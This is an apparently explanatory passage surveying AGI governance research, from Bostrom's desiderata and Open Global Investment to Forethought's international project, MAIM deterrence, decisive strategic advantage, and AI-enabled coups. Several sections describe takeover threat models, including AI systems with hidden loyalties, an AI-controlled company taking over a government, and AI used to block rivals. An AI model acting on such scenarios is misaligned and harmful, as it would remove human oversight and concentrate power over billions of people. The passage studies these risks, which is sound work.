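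They sorted the desiderata into four groups. One group, efficiency, concerns the total benefit available, including how to avoid losing all of it. For instance, if superintelligence led to the discovery of a cheap weapon that could destroy humanity, someone would need to be able to stop it from spreading, perhaps through worldwide surveillance.

Allocation is about who gets what. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of a catastrophe, so she has a fair claim to some of the benefits if things go well.

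The population group deals with new beings, especially digital minds whose welfare might matter morally. If such minds could vote and copy themselves, a faction could win elections by making copies. A society would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new ones, or let political power go to whoever could pay for the most copies.

Process concerns how people make decisions. Many deals are acceptable only because both sides consent, but consent would mean little if an AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. More generally, they wanted institutions that could revise old principles when the circumstances behind them changed.

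The approach works well when a goal becomes so cheap that hardly anyone has reason to oppose it. It is less neutral about continuity, the desideratum that wealth and power should not shift or concentrate more than necessary. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged that if everyone swapped positions at random, people who are now poor would gain on average and current elites would lose. The desiderata can also conflict, since a government that can quickly impose decisions on the whole world may be easier to turn into a dictatorship.

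*Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* did not claim to list every desideratum, and it left the design of institutions to later researchers. One reader, who wrote *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, could not tell how complete the list was or the reason for making it so early.

### The long reflection and Karnofsky's call for research

Another response to disagreement about values is to postpone the biggest decisions. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord popularised the idea of a long reflection, a period in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, would work out what it values before doing anything irreversible. This would avoid committing the future to one generation's beliefs. But it would still need institutions, because someone would have to stop impatient groups from acting alone, possibly for a very long time, and then give up that power.

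In April 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked in *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)* what system of governance people should choose if they could design one from scratch (Karnofsky 2022). He had talked to the heads of more than three organisations that found the usual structures unsatisfactory. An AI company that might change the world has good reason not to leave every decision to its shareholders. But a non-profit board may answer to nobody, founders who hold most of the votes have nearly dictatorial power, and a small start-up would struggle to hold a worldwide election. Karnofsky wanted to refer such companies to an expert who knew all the options, but he could not find one.

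He collected some unusual options himself. A country could choose 1,000 citizens at random, pay them to study the candidates for several months, and let them elect the president. A legislature could divide a $1 trillion budget in proportion to votes, so that a group with 20 percent of the seats would control $200 billion. A constitution could require the country to choose a new constitution at set intervals.

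Karnofsky was also interested in how a person should act when torn between moral theories. One proposal is to imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to its plausibility. Under ordinary majority rule, a theory with 80 percent of the seats would win every vote. Under "proportional chances voting", a bill's probability of passing equals its share of the vote. Members negotiate before the lottery, and a minority can bargain with its votes because they affect the odds. Designs for fair institutions might therefore also help with moral uncertainty.

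He suggested inventing new designs, analysing them with economic theory, and collecting reports of how unusual structures have worked in companies, co-operatives and even group houses. He expected the last task to be difficult because an organisation's culture and leaders often matter more than its written rules.

Little work followed, at GovAI or elsewhere. The essay *What if AI development goes well?* used Dafoe's term and proposed asking what constitution a private laboratory committed to safety would have. *Cause exploration governance design and formation*, whose writer had reached similar ideas independently of Karnofsky, recommended governance design as a cause and urged researchers to move quickly from theory to experiments. AI companies ran some experiments themselves. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, is an attempt to solve the problem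 Karnofsky described.

### Arguments about whether to do this research

One reason for neglecting ideal governance is that it is very speculative. Dafoe himself warned that advanced AI could make older insights about government less relevant. A constitution for a world with billions of digital minds may rest on assumptions that turn out to be wrong, while a company can use a better safety test immediately.

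The research also had no obvious audience in 2023. Governments wanted rules they could adopt soon, and no official had the job of designing institutions for the world after AGI. The AI companies Karnofsky discussed were a possible audience, but they needed advice on company charters more than on world government.

A more serious worry is that people disagree about values, and the field was small and concentrated in a few Western institutions. If its members produced the only finished blueprint and powerful people adopted it in a crisis, a few researchers could shape the lives of billions who had never been asked. This is a strong objection to promoting a single plan, but a much weaker one to research that compares several plans, which could help others notice flaws in the one being proposed.

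The main argument for starting early is that institutions are hard to change later. As Karnofsky notes, an organisation can usually change its rules only by following its existing ones. Over time, more people also gain a stake in the existing arrangement. But early designs do not always last. OpenAI's profit cap lasted only six years, so a good design must also withstand pressure from the people it constrains.

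Another reason for this research is that negotiators may need a plan at short notice, as MacAskill argued in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). If an event suddenly changed political opinion, leaders might set up an international AGI project quickly, and they would do better with a design that others had already examined. This argument holds even if such an event is unlikely, because paying a few researchers is a small expense compared with the harm a badly designed world institution could do.

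### Bostrom's Open Global Investment

The first of the detailed designs, Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), proposed that private companies develop AGI and let people and governments worldwide buy their shares. This is closer to the existing economy than the earlier literature might suggest, and Bostrom described it as basically the status quo, improved in some respects. He was not highly confident in the proposal, but wanted people to be able to compare it with more radical plans.

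In one version, a single American company, AGI Corp, leads the field. Individuals, pension funds, charities and foreign governments buy its shares, and even a rival such as China may own perhaps up to 20 percent. The US government sets safety rules and can stop the company from releasing a dangerous product. The government also promises not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it, or force foreigners to sell. To give AGI Corp a long lead, governments could subsidise it and obstruct its competitors. Another version has several companies and none of this help. Bostrom took no position on which version is better, because competition speeds up innovation but gives a cautious leader less time to test its systems.

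He expected wide ownership to protect the company. If politicians and wealthy families in many countries held shares, a government seizure of the company would cost them money. Foreign rivals that expected to share in the profits would have a little less reason to race or to sabotage the project. The company could also place data centres abroad and give several countries cryptographic keys, so that the computers would keep running only while enough of those countries, perhaps more than a third, kept sending approval.

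Bostrom preferred to rely on property law because he thought it more dependable than treaties. During the Second World War, the United States and Britain agreed in writing to keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. Congress can override a treaty with a later law. By contrast, the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts.

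This protection is weakest in a security crisis, when investors would need it most. Bostrom acknowledged that the US has frozen or seized foreigners' assets during such crises, and a contest over superintelligence could easily become one. Compensated investors would get their money back but not their votes. A government that expected superintelligence to bring it decisive power might think the compensation well worth paying.

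Bostrom also argued that open investment would be fairer than a project owned by the US government. He compared them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2 percent of the world's people, held equal shares and everyone else held none, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimated the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92.

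That difference is real but hardly applies to the poorest people, who own almost no shares in either case. The calculation also assumes that people would own AGI companies as widely as they own shares in general, and that votes would follow ownership. But Bostrom's example includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each. If these made up 1 percent of the shares and the rest had one vote each, the founders would control 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91 percent.

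In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader objected that the plan would legitimise enormous gains for founders and early investors, who the reader believed had made a catastrophe more likely. A reply suggested that governments could tax the largest gains more heavily, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on gains above $1 trillion. The model is compatible with moderate redistribution of this kind but not with a tax close to 100 percent.

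Anthropic's public offering in 2026 was a step towards Bostrom's ideal because it let many more people buy part of a leading AI company, although its founders kept a majority of the general vote. Sanders's bill for a half share, also from 2026, was a step away from that ideal because it is close to what Bostrom wanted governments to promise not to do.

### Forethought's international AGI project

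MacAskill preferred to put governments in charge. His model was Intelsat, an international organisation that governments created to build and own a satellite communications network. Members bought shares and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar had argued in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* that Intelsat was a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce rather than war or science.

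The US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would found the project, together with countries essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill left out Taiwan in the hope that China might join later. Members would ban training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI. Because it would have a monopoly, the project could slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it.

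Forethought proposes giving the US 52 percent of the equity and votes, and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models, half divided equally among them and half by population. Governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries could vote.

A simple majority decides most matters, so the US could settle them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release it, need two-thirds of the votes and require two-thirds of the founders to agree. With nine founders, the US would have to persuade five others, and any four founders could block a decision.

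The rule about founders is probably the more important check. Suppose companies bought the whole 23 percent and those shares carried no votes. Unless the treaty fixed the American share of votes at 52 percent, the US would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 percent, which is enough to pass the two-thirds test by itself.

MacAskill added physical safeguards in case the US tried to take over. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founders would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds. A kill switch that one government could use alone would let that government threaten to shut down the project to win a concession. Bostrom's scheme, in which several countries must act together, largely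 avoids this danger.

The US would have to give up some freedom of action to join. In return, other countries would help pay for training runs, whose cost might reach $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and the US would secure its supply of chips. Other countries could also pressure the US by withholding the machines that chip factories need. MacAskill thought such pressure was far more plausible if governments believed superintelligence was close, because they would then fear losing all their power.

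He tentatively considered this the best feasible option, but worried about bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power in one project. He did not plan to continue the research. The draft treaty is temporary, and its members would have to agree on a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

### Control, benefits and capture in the rival designs

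Bostrom and MacAskill both compared their designs with a project run by the US government. MacAskill also considered one led by the United Nations, which he thought would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible.

| Design | Who decides | Who benefits | Main protection against capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Global Investment | Company boards and shareholders, under government rules | Shareholders worldwide, and the public through taxes | Property law, widespread ownership and data centres abroad |
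| Forethought's international project | Member governments, with the US deciding most matters | Investors, and countries that stop training frontier models | Founders' consent, divided models and kill switches |
| US government project | The US government | Mainly Americans, unless the US agrees to share | American courts, Congress and elections |
| UN-led project | Many governments | Potentially every country | Rivalry among members, which could also cause deadlock |

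The girl in Azerbaijan does poorly under both new designs. Open Global Investment gives her a share only if her family, her government or a charity buys one. In Forethought's project, Azerbaijan would get a free share of about 0.03 percent of the equity if every country qualified. If the project were worth $10 trillion, that share would be worth roughly $300 per Azerbaijani. Azerbaijan would have no seat on the governing board, which is for countries with more than 1 percent of the investment. India's free share would be only about 0.9 percent, so even India would need to invest to get a seat.

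Both designs trade fairness for a better chance that powerful countries and companies will accept them. This is a reasonable trade if the alternative is a project that excludes everyone outside the US. Neither is an ideal in Dafoe's sense, because both start from the current distribution of power and try to limit the damage. They differ most on who should restrain the US. Bostrom relies on investors and courts, which already exist but may lose their influence in an emergency. MacAskill relies on allied governments having physical control over part of the project, which would be much more difficult to arrange, though the US would find it harder to ignore.

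### "Better Futures" and what to aim for

Bostrom intended his model for the period before full superintelligence. He found it very difficult to imagine good government for a world of humans and countless kinds of digital minds, and hoped that AI advisers would help with later reforms. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, MacAskill argued that people should already be working to make that later world better.

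The argument treats the expected value of the future as the probability that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future is if it does. Suppose the probability of survival is 80 percent, and a typical surviving world achieves 10 percent of the value of the best one possible. The expected value is 8 percent of the maximum. Eliminating every risk to survival would raise it only to 10 percent, while making the surviving world three times as good would raise it to 24 percent. MacAskill concluded in *Introducing Better Futures* that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority, because improving the surviving world is more neglected and has more room for progress but is probably harder.

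A pleasant future could fall far short of the best one if several things have to go right. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse modelled the value of the future as a product of many factors, each between 0 and 1. With ten factors at 0.8, the product is about 0.11. On this model, a free and rich society could still lose most of the possible value by mistreating digital minds or using the resources of space badly.

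*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that this model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as those with enormous numbers of suffering minds. In such cases survival makes the outcome worse, and preventing terrible futures may deserve more effort than pursuing the best one. The result also depends heavily on how many factors are multiplied together. With hundreds of them, the average future might have almost none of the possible value, and improving it would seem overwhelmingly important even if success were very unlikely. The model helps explain why survival may not be enough, but it cannot settle how people should divide their effort.

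MacAskill's suggested areas of work include AI rights, the governance of space and better collective decision-making. Bostrom and colleagues had already included several of these in their desiderata. MacAskill also argued that decisions made fairly soon could fix the course of the future for a very long time.

MacAskill proposed aiming for "viatopia", a condition from which society can steer itself towards something good, to avoid imposing a blueprint. According to a summary of the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he compares this to the US Constitutional Convention, whose delegates agreed on a process and left room for experiment. Viatopia has much in common with the long reflection, but it puts more emphasis on how widely to distribute power and when to make major decisions. Those are also political choices, so viatopia reduces the problem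 of disputed values but does not remove it.

Other researchers turned to post-AGI governance, the study of how a world that already contains AGI should be governed. In July 2025, some of them met in Vancouver for a workshop called "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria: Are There Any Good Ones?" At Forethought, part of the work moved from institutions to AI systems themselves. In March 2026, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson published two articles, one on the importance of AI character and one on when an AI should act for the good of society without being told to.

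## Domination by one actor: the singleton and decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom and MacAskill both looked for ways to stop a single government from capturing an AGI project and using it to dominate others. Researchers had discussed that danger long before anyone designed safeguards against it. Bostrom supplied most of the vocabulary for that discussion, and in his early work he saw some advantages in a single power governing the world.

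### Bostrom's two terms

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can defeat any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls major matters such as taxation and the division of territory.

A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist would each be a singleton. Bostrom also included a moral code. If the code told people to favour others who followed it, and they could check who did, everyone might eventually find it worthwhile to join. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. A singleton's citizens could elect its leaders and live very differently from one another, and a machine in charge might do so little beyond keeping the peace that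 people rarely noticed it.

All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a rush to use up the resources of space. Bostrom also hoped that a singleton set up in advance could prevent a small group from using a technological breakthrough to take everything. He worried most that a bad singleton would ruin the whole civilisation. Neighbours can correct a badly run state by drawing away its citizens, giving it successes to copy, or intervening when it falls far enough behind. A singleton has no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance a bad one might last forever. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind.

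*Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as technology and other strengths sufficient for an actor to achieve "complete world domination". An actor with this advantage may not use it, and a singleton is only one possible result if it does. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and may have had such an advantage, or been close to one, but it did not try to conquer the world.

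### From a fast takeoff to a singleton

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. The argument that it could end in a singleton has four premises:

1. Takeoff is fast, taking days, weeks or perhaps months, because AI does the research that improves AI.
2. One project begins takeoff before its rivals, and they cannot catch up by copying, spying or buying its technology.
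3. The project can turn superintelligence into power over the physical world, for example through weapons, hacking, persuasion or new industries.
4. The project, or the AI itself, uses that power to stop anyone else from catching up.

The first three premises imply that the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, and the fourth implies that it uses the advantage to form a singleton. Bostrom thought that if takeoff lasted only days or weeks, two projects would probably not go through it at the same time. If it lasted decades, many projects would go through it at once, and none would get far ahead. If it lasted some months, either outcome was possible.

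The conclusion is less likely than any one of the premises. Someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion only about 24 percent, but that is still a high probability for the permanent rule of one actor. The restraint the US showed in the 1940s offers limited comfort. People hold back from conquest because they dislike risk, distrust their own plans or cannot agree among themselves, and Bostrom pointed out that an AI might have none of these reasons.

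### How much a six-month lead is worth

The speed of takeoff matters because a fixed lead in time is worth more when progress is faster. If capability doubles every *D* months and the leader is *L* months ahead of a follower on the same path, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). A six-month lead then gives these results:

| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
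|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

The number of followers who would have to pool their efforts to outmatch the leader rises from two at the top of the table to more than 64 at the bottom, assuming that their capabilities add up.

When capability grows exponentially, its doubling time is constant, so a leader six months ahead of a follower keeps the same capability ratio. If the doubling time is a year, the leader stays 1.4 times as capable. When growth is faster than exponential, the doubling time shrinks. The ratio then widens even if the follower stays six months behind, because the leader reaches each faster stage first. If the doubling time falls from a year to a month and stays there, the ratio rises from 1.4 to 64.

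Nobody knows what ratio would be decisive. An AI that does 64 times as much research does not give its owner 64 times as many submarines, because shipyards take time to build. The calculation also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, and much of the later dispute was about that assumption.

### Garfinkel's doubts and Kokotajlo's reply

Ben Garfinkel became one of the best-known critics of the older arguments from within the field. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) accepted that AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution, but argued for measured scepticism about what followed from that. A technology can be very important without giving anyone a good opportunity to influence its long-term effects. For instance, it is hard to see what a concerned person in the early years of farming could have done to make today's world better.

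Garfinkel went further in an interview for 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He thought the classic arguments relied too much on a "brain in a box" scenario, in which the world looks much as it does now until a single system suddenly appears that can do nearly everything. If abilities instead improve smoothly and at different times, many organisations will have powerful AI before anyone has superintelligence. They will also see problems in weaker systems and have a chance to correct them. This undermines the case for a sudden, decisive lead, but Garfinkel still took seriously the possibility that AI could affect the long term through political instability or the lock-in of bad institutions.

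Another influential sceptic was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected the future to be like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took this to mean that no single project could dominate. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture for the sake of argument and still saw at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project could gain a decisive advantage.

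Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, based his case on military history. He used the Elo rating system from chess, in which a 400-point gap gives the stronger player about a 90 percent chance of winning. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country would have been at least 400 points ahead of the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten everyone in 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, he reasoned, a lead of four months to three years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times faster.

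Critics told Kokotajlo that a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined to get so far ahead. He replied that a project can use every public discovery as well as its own secret ones, so the leader needs only to keep more secrets than the next project. England had tried and failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but keeping secrets is easier for a company than for a whole economy. If research sped up 10 or 100 times, spying would not speed up to match. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union did not have a bomb until four years after the United States.

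He later withdrew part of this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. If the world discovers 100 ideas a year, a company with 300 ideas that nobody else knows is three years ahead. If the world starts discovering 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give the company a lead of less than four months. It would need ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

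Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind behind both cars, which represents public research, the distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks sharply. The leader therefore keeps its lead only if it produces a large share of all progress itself. Kokotajlo guessed that 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a company.

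The correction makes domination by one company much less likely if research is widely spread, but the rest of the argument still holds when one organisation does a large part of the work. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily. Kokotajlo said he had imagined a company, probably one already controlled by its own AI, taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than fighting it.

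### Belfield's warning and the regulators' priorities

Seeking a decisive lead may be a bad idea even if it is achievable. Haydn Belfield, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued in 2022 that the field had talked a lot about races and too little about the opposite danger, dominance by a single AI project. Belfield argued that no single company or country, whether China, the US or an EU member, could legitimately make such large decisions for all of humanity. Belfield also thought dominance would be unsafe, because monopolists such as Standard Oil and the East India companies had often cut corners, and a project without rivals would have more opportunity to misuse its systems.

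The point about legitimacy is the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on how fast takeoff is or how competent the winner is. The historical examples are more mixed, since companies in fierce competition also cut corners.

Belfield recommended competition law and safety regulation for companies, and international constraints for states. His example was the early 1950s, when many in the American elite wanted to use nuclear weapons in Korea and protests at home and abroad helped to restrain Eisenhower. The US then had a very large nuclear lead, though not the monopoly Belfield suggested. He said little about how his two goals conflict. Breaking up a dominant company adds competitors to a race, and merging competitors to end a race creates a dominant project.

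These ideas were of little use to regulators in 2023. A regulator needs something it can measure in a company or a model, but a decisive advantage depends on how far behind rivals are. The same model might give its owner overwhelming power if rivals were two years behind but not if they were two weeks behind, so testing the model alone could not show whether its owner had such an advantage. "Frontier AI Regulation" instead focused on abilities that testers could look for in one system at a time, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

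Regulating to prevent domination was also politically difficult, because the actor most likely to dominate the world might be the regulator's own government, or a company that the government regards as a national asset. Ministers have much less reason to limit their own country's lead than to regulate a dangerous product. Eoghan Stafford's proposal to test models for their usefulness to autocrats was a partial exception, but it was aimed more at foreign dictatorships than at a seizure of power in Washington or London.

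### Deterring a bid for monopoly

The idea returned to prominence in 2024, at first among people who wanted the US to win, though they rarely used Bostrom's phrase. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies, and that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote of a decisive economic and military advantage.

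Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, a rival that expects to lose the race has a strong reason to start a war before its opponent has superintelligence. The paper argued that a race would also make developers more likely to lose control of their AI, and would endanger liberal democracy in the country that won.

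In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. It argues that a state trying to build superintelligence alone will either lose or keep control of the system, and that both outcomes threaten the survival of other states. Those states will therefore sabotage the project before it succeeds, through anything from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. The paper concludes that a state expecting this response has little reason to try.

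They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It was one part of a larger plan, the Multipolar Strategy, which also included keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists and staying competitive with rival states. The plan rejected a bid for monopoly, even by the United States.

Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND soon criticised the proposal, and Mazarr restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Without nuclear weapons, neither the US nor China could destroy hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory. Neither would have good enough intelligence to know when to strike, since progress in AI has no obvious threshold. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might also be able to block the attack. Each side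 would watch the other with near paranoia, and a misreading could start a war.

Mazarr also thought the Cold War comparison was wrong because MAIM creates the opposite incentive. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first. Under MAIM, the side that waits too long loses, which gives each side a reason to strike early.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic and treats deterrence as promising alongside cooperation, especially if an adversary is close to a decisive advantage. But it expects deterrence to slow AI development for a while, not to halt it permanently. It also argues that if defences make AI projects very hard to hack or sabotage, the only remaining threat is a missile attack, and the arrangement becomes far more dangerous.

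Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that powerful states would probably threaten to sabotage a rival's project whether or not anyone recommended it, and that it therefore makes sense to add measures that stabilise the confrontation. This is a good reply to the complaint that MAIM is provocative, but a weaker one to the complaint about thresholds, because stabilising measures work only if both sides can tell which projects would justify an attack.

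Mazarr's own proposal is for the US and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also collect better intelligence, keep up in AI development, and spread out and protect its computers so that a first strike could not succeed. He thought this would be enough because superintelligence would arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so there would be no moment when one side could impose its will. Even with superintelligence, a country would still have to test scientific discoveries and manufacture new weapons.

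Mazarr's argument depends heavily on that expectation. If capability doubles every year, a country that is six months behind has time to adjust, but if it doubled every month, his promises would come under great strain. He acknowledged that leaders might act on a false belief in a sudden breakthrough. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise advised the US to make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter new weapons. They presented this as a way to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and explicitly not as a strategy for winning.

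### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Sabotage and deterrence depend on other states recognising a bid for dominance. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considered how a country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output just by growing faster, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Other states might then have nothing obvious to retaliate against.

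Economies now grow roughly exponentially, so two that grow at the same rate keep their relative sizes. AGI might change this, because a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which are a form of labour and would produce still more output. Bigger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth that much, and Davidson called his conclusions tentative.

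He illustrated the effect with a simple formula, in which *Y*₀ is a country's initial output, *k* is a constant and *t* is time:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

The growth rate is *k* times current output. Suppose a leading country produces 60 units and everyone else, trading together, produces 40. If *k* is 0.001, the leader initially grows 6 percent a year and the others grow 4 percent.

| Years | Leader's output | Output of everyone else | Leader's share of the total |
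|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 percent |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69 percent |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86 percent |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98 percent |

Shortly afterwards the formula gives the leader infinite output, so it can apply only before growth meets physical limits. It also shows why the leader must start with more than half of world output. If the leader started with 40 units and the others traded freely as a group with 60, the group would outgrow the leader.

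The US produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson noted that Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would rise to about 73 percent. The US and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they could outgrow the rest of the world as a bloc.

No country makes everything it needs, and a break in trade would be expensive. The US, for example, would have to reproduce the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing advanced chips. But Davidson thought a leading country might accept a temporary loss, or separate its economy gradually, if growth was fast enough for it to recover soon.

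He gave more weight to the objection that technology spreads. Countries behind the frontier can copy what others have discovered, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. AI may spread even more easily. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on American training techniques, and a customer who pays to use a model can train another one on its answers. American AI companies would also want to sell abroad. If their systems taught German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany.

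A leader could prevent this only with a large, well-coordinated effort, including banning its own companies from profitable sales. Davidson was unsure whether any country would do so. A RAND report describes the same disagreement more generally. Some analysts expect rivals to imitate and catch up, as with earlier technologies, while others think an AGI leader could entrench its position permanently. The two camps have lacked a common framework for distinguishing these cases.

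A bloc that outgrew its rivals might also split. If 100 people held equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could band together and leave the other 49 behind, but 26 of those 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thought a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

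Claiming resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that produced 90 percent of world output and claimed a similar share of the solar system would keep its position even after others copied its technology.

Davidson also tested whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else, who together own about $400 trillion of factories, machines and other productive assets. A company that began with $1 trillion of self-replicating machinery would have $512 trillion after nine months if the machinery doubled every month, but only about $1.7 trillion if it doubled every year. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, so he thought the company would probably fail. He later considered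 its success more plausible, because AI research might speed up sharply before the nine months began. However, the government would have strong security reasons to step in.

### Seizing power from inside a state

An effort to outgrow the world would conflict with the values of most Americans and the interests of many American companies. Davidson thought such an effort more likely if a small group had first taken control of the government. He had studied such takeovers with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in April 2025.

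Seizing a country has always required the help of many people. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders or warn the public. If AI systems did most of their work, a leader could do without them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identified three broad risk factors. Institutions might replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to the person at the top instead of the law. Someone might build hidden loyalties into systems that other people trust. And a few people, perhaps the heads of one AI company or some senior officials, might have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

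Unlike Bostrom's argument, this one requires the group to have a lead only over its fellow citizens, not the whole world, which is much easier to get if a company keeps its best model for internal use. It could happen even if takeoff were fairly slow and several countries had similar AI. Kokotajlo had raised a related concern about companies taking over governments, though he was mostly worried about companies that AI already controlled.

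The purpose had changed too. Bostrom had listed the good a singleton might do, and Kokotajlo had suggested that a responsible project with a decisive advantage could help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. On that view, it made sense to ask which project should gain the advantage first. The coups report instead recommends safeguards against everyone, including the leaders of democratic governments and safety-minded companies. Developers would train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup and let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. Several independent bodies would have access to the most powerful systems, so that a president, for example, could not have them while the legislature and courts had none.

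These measures are more practical than a plan for world government, and a company could adopt some of them immediately. They fit into safety policies, contracts and audits, which regulators already understand. Their weak point is enforcement against the government itself, since a president who controls the armed forces may order a supplier to remove the restrictions. Even a skilled auditor may also struggle to find a hidden loyalty.

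## Mathematical models of a race to AGI

A company or country that fears domination by a rival has a strong reason to finish first, even if it has to neglect safety. Dafoe asked in his 2018 agenda whether a race becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. Researchers study such questions with race models, in which rivals trade safety against speed. Modellers mostly agree that hostility between rivals is dangerous, but disagree about whether it helps for rivals to know each other's progress.

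### "Racing to the Precipice"

The best-known model is older than the agenda. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The Future of Humanity Institute released it as a report, and a journal published it in 2016. Bova and colleagues later added the Windfall Clause to this model.

As in their version, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity.

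Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader's safety level, *s*₁, then follows in four steps:

1. If the laggard lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*₁. The laggard expects (1 − *e*)*s*₁.
2. To overtake the leader, the laggard must reduce its own safety to just below *s*₁ − Δ. It would then win, and expect slightly less than *s*₁ − Δ.
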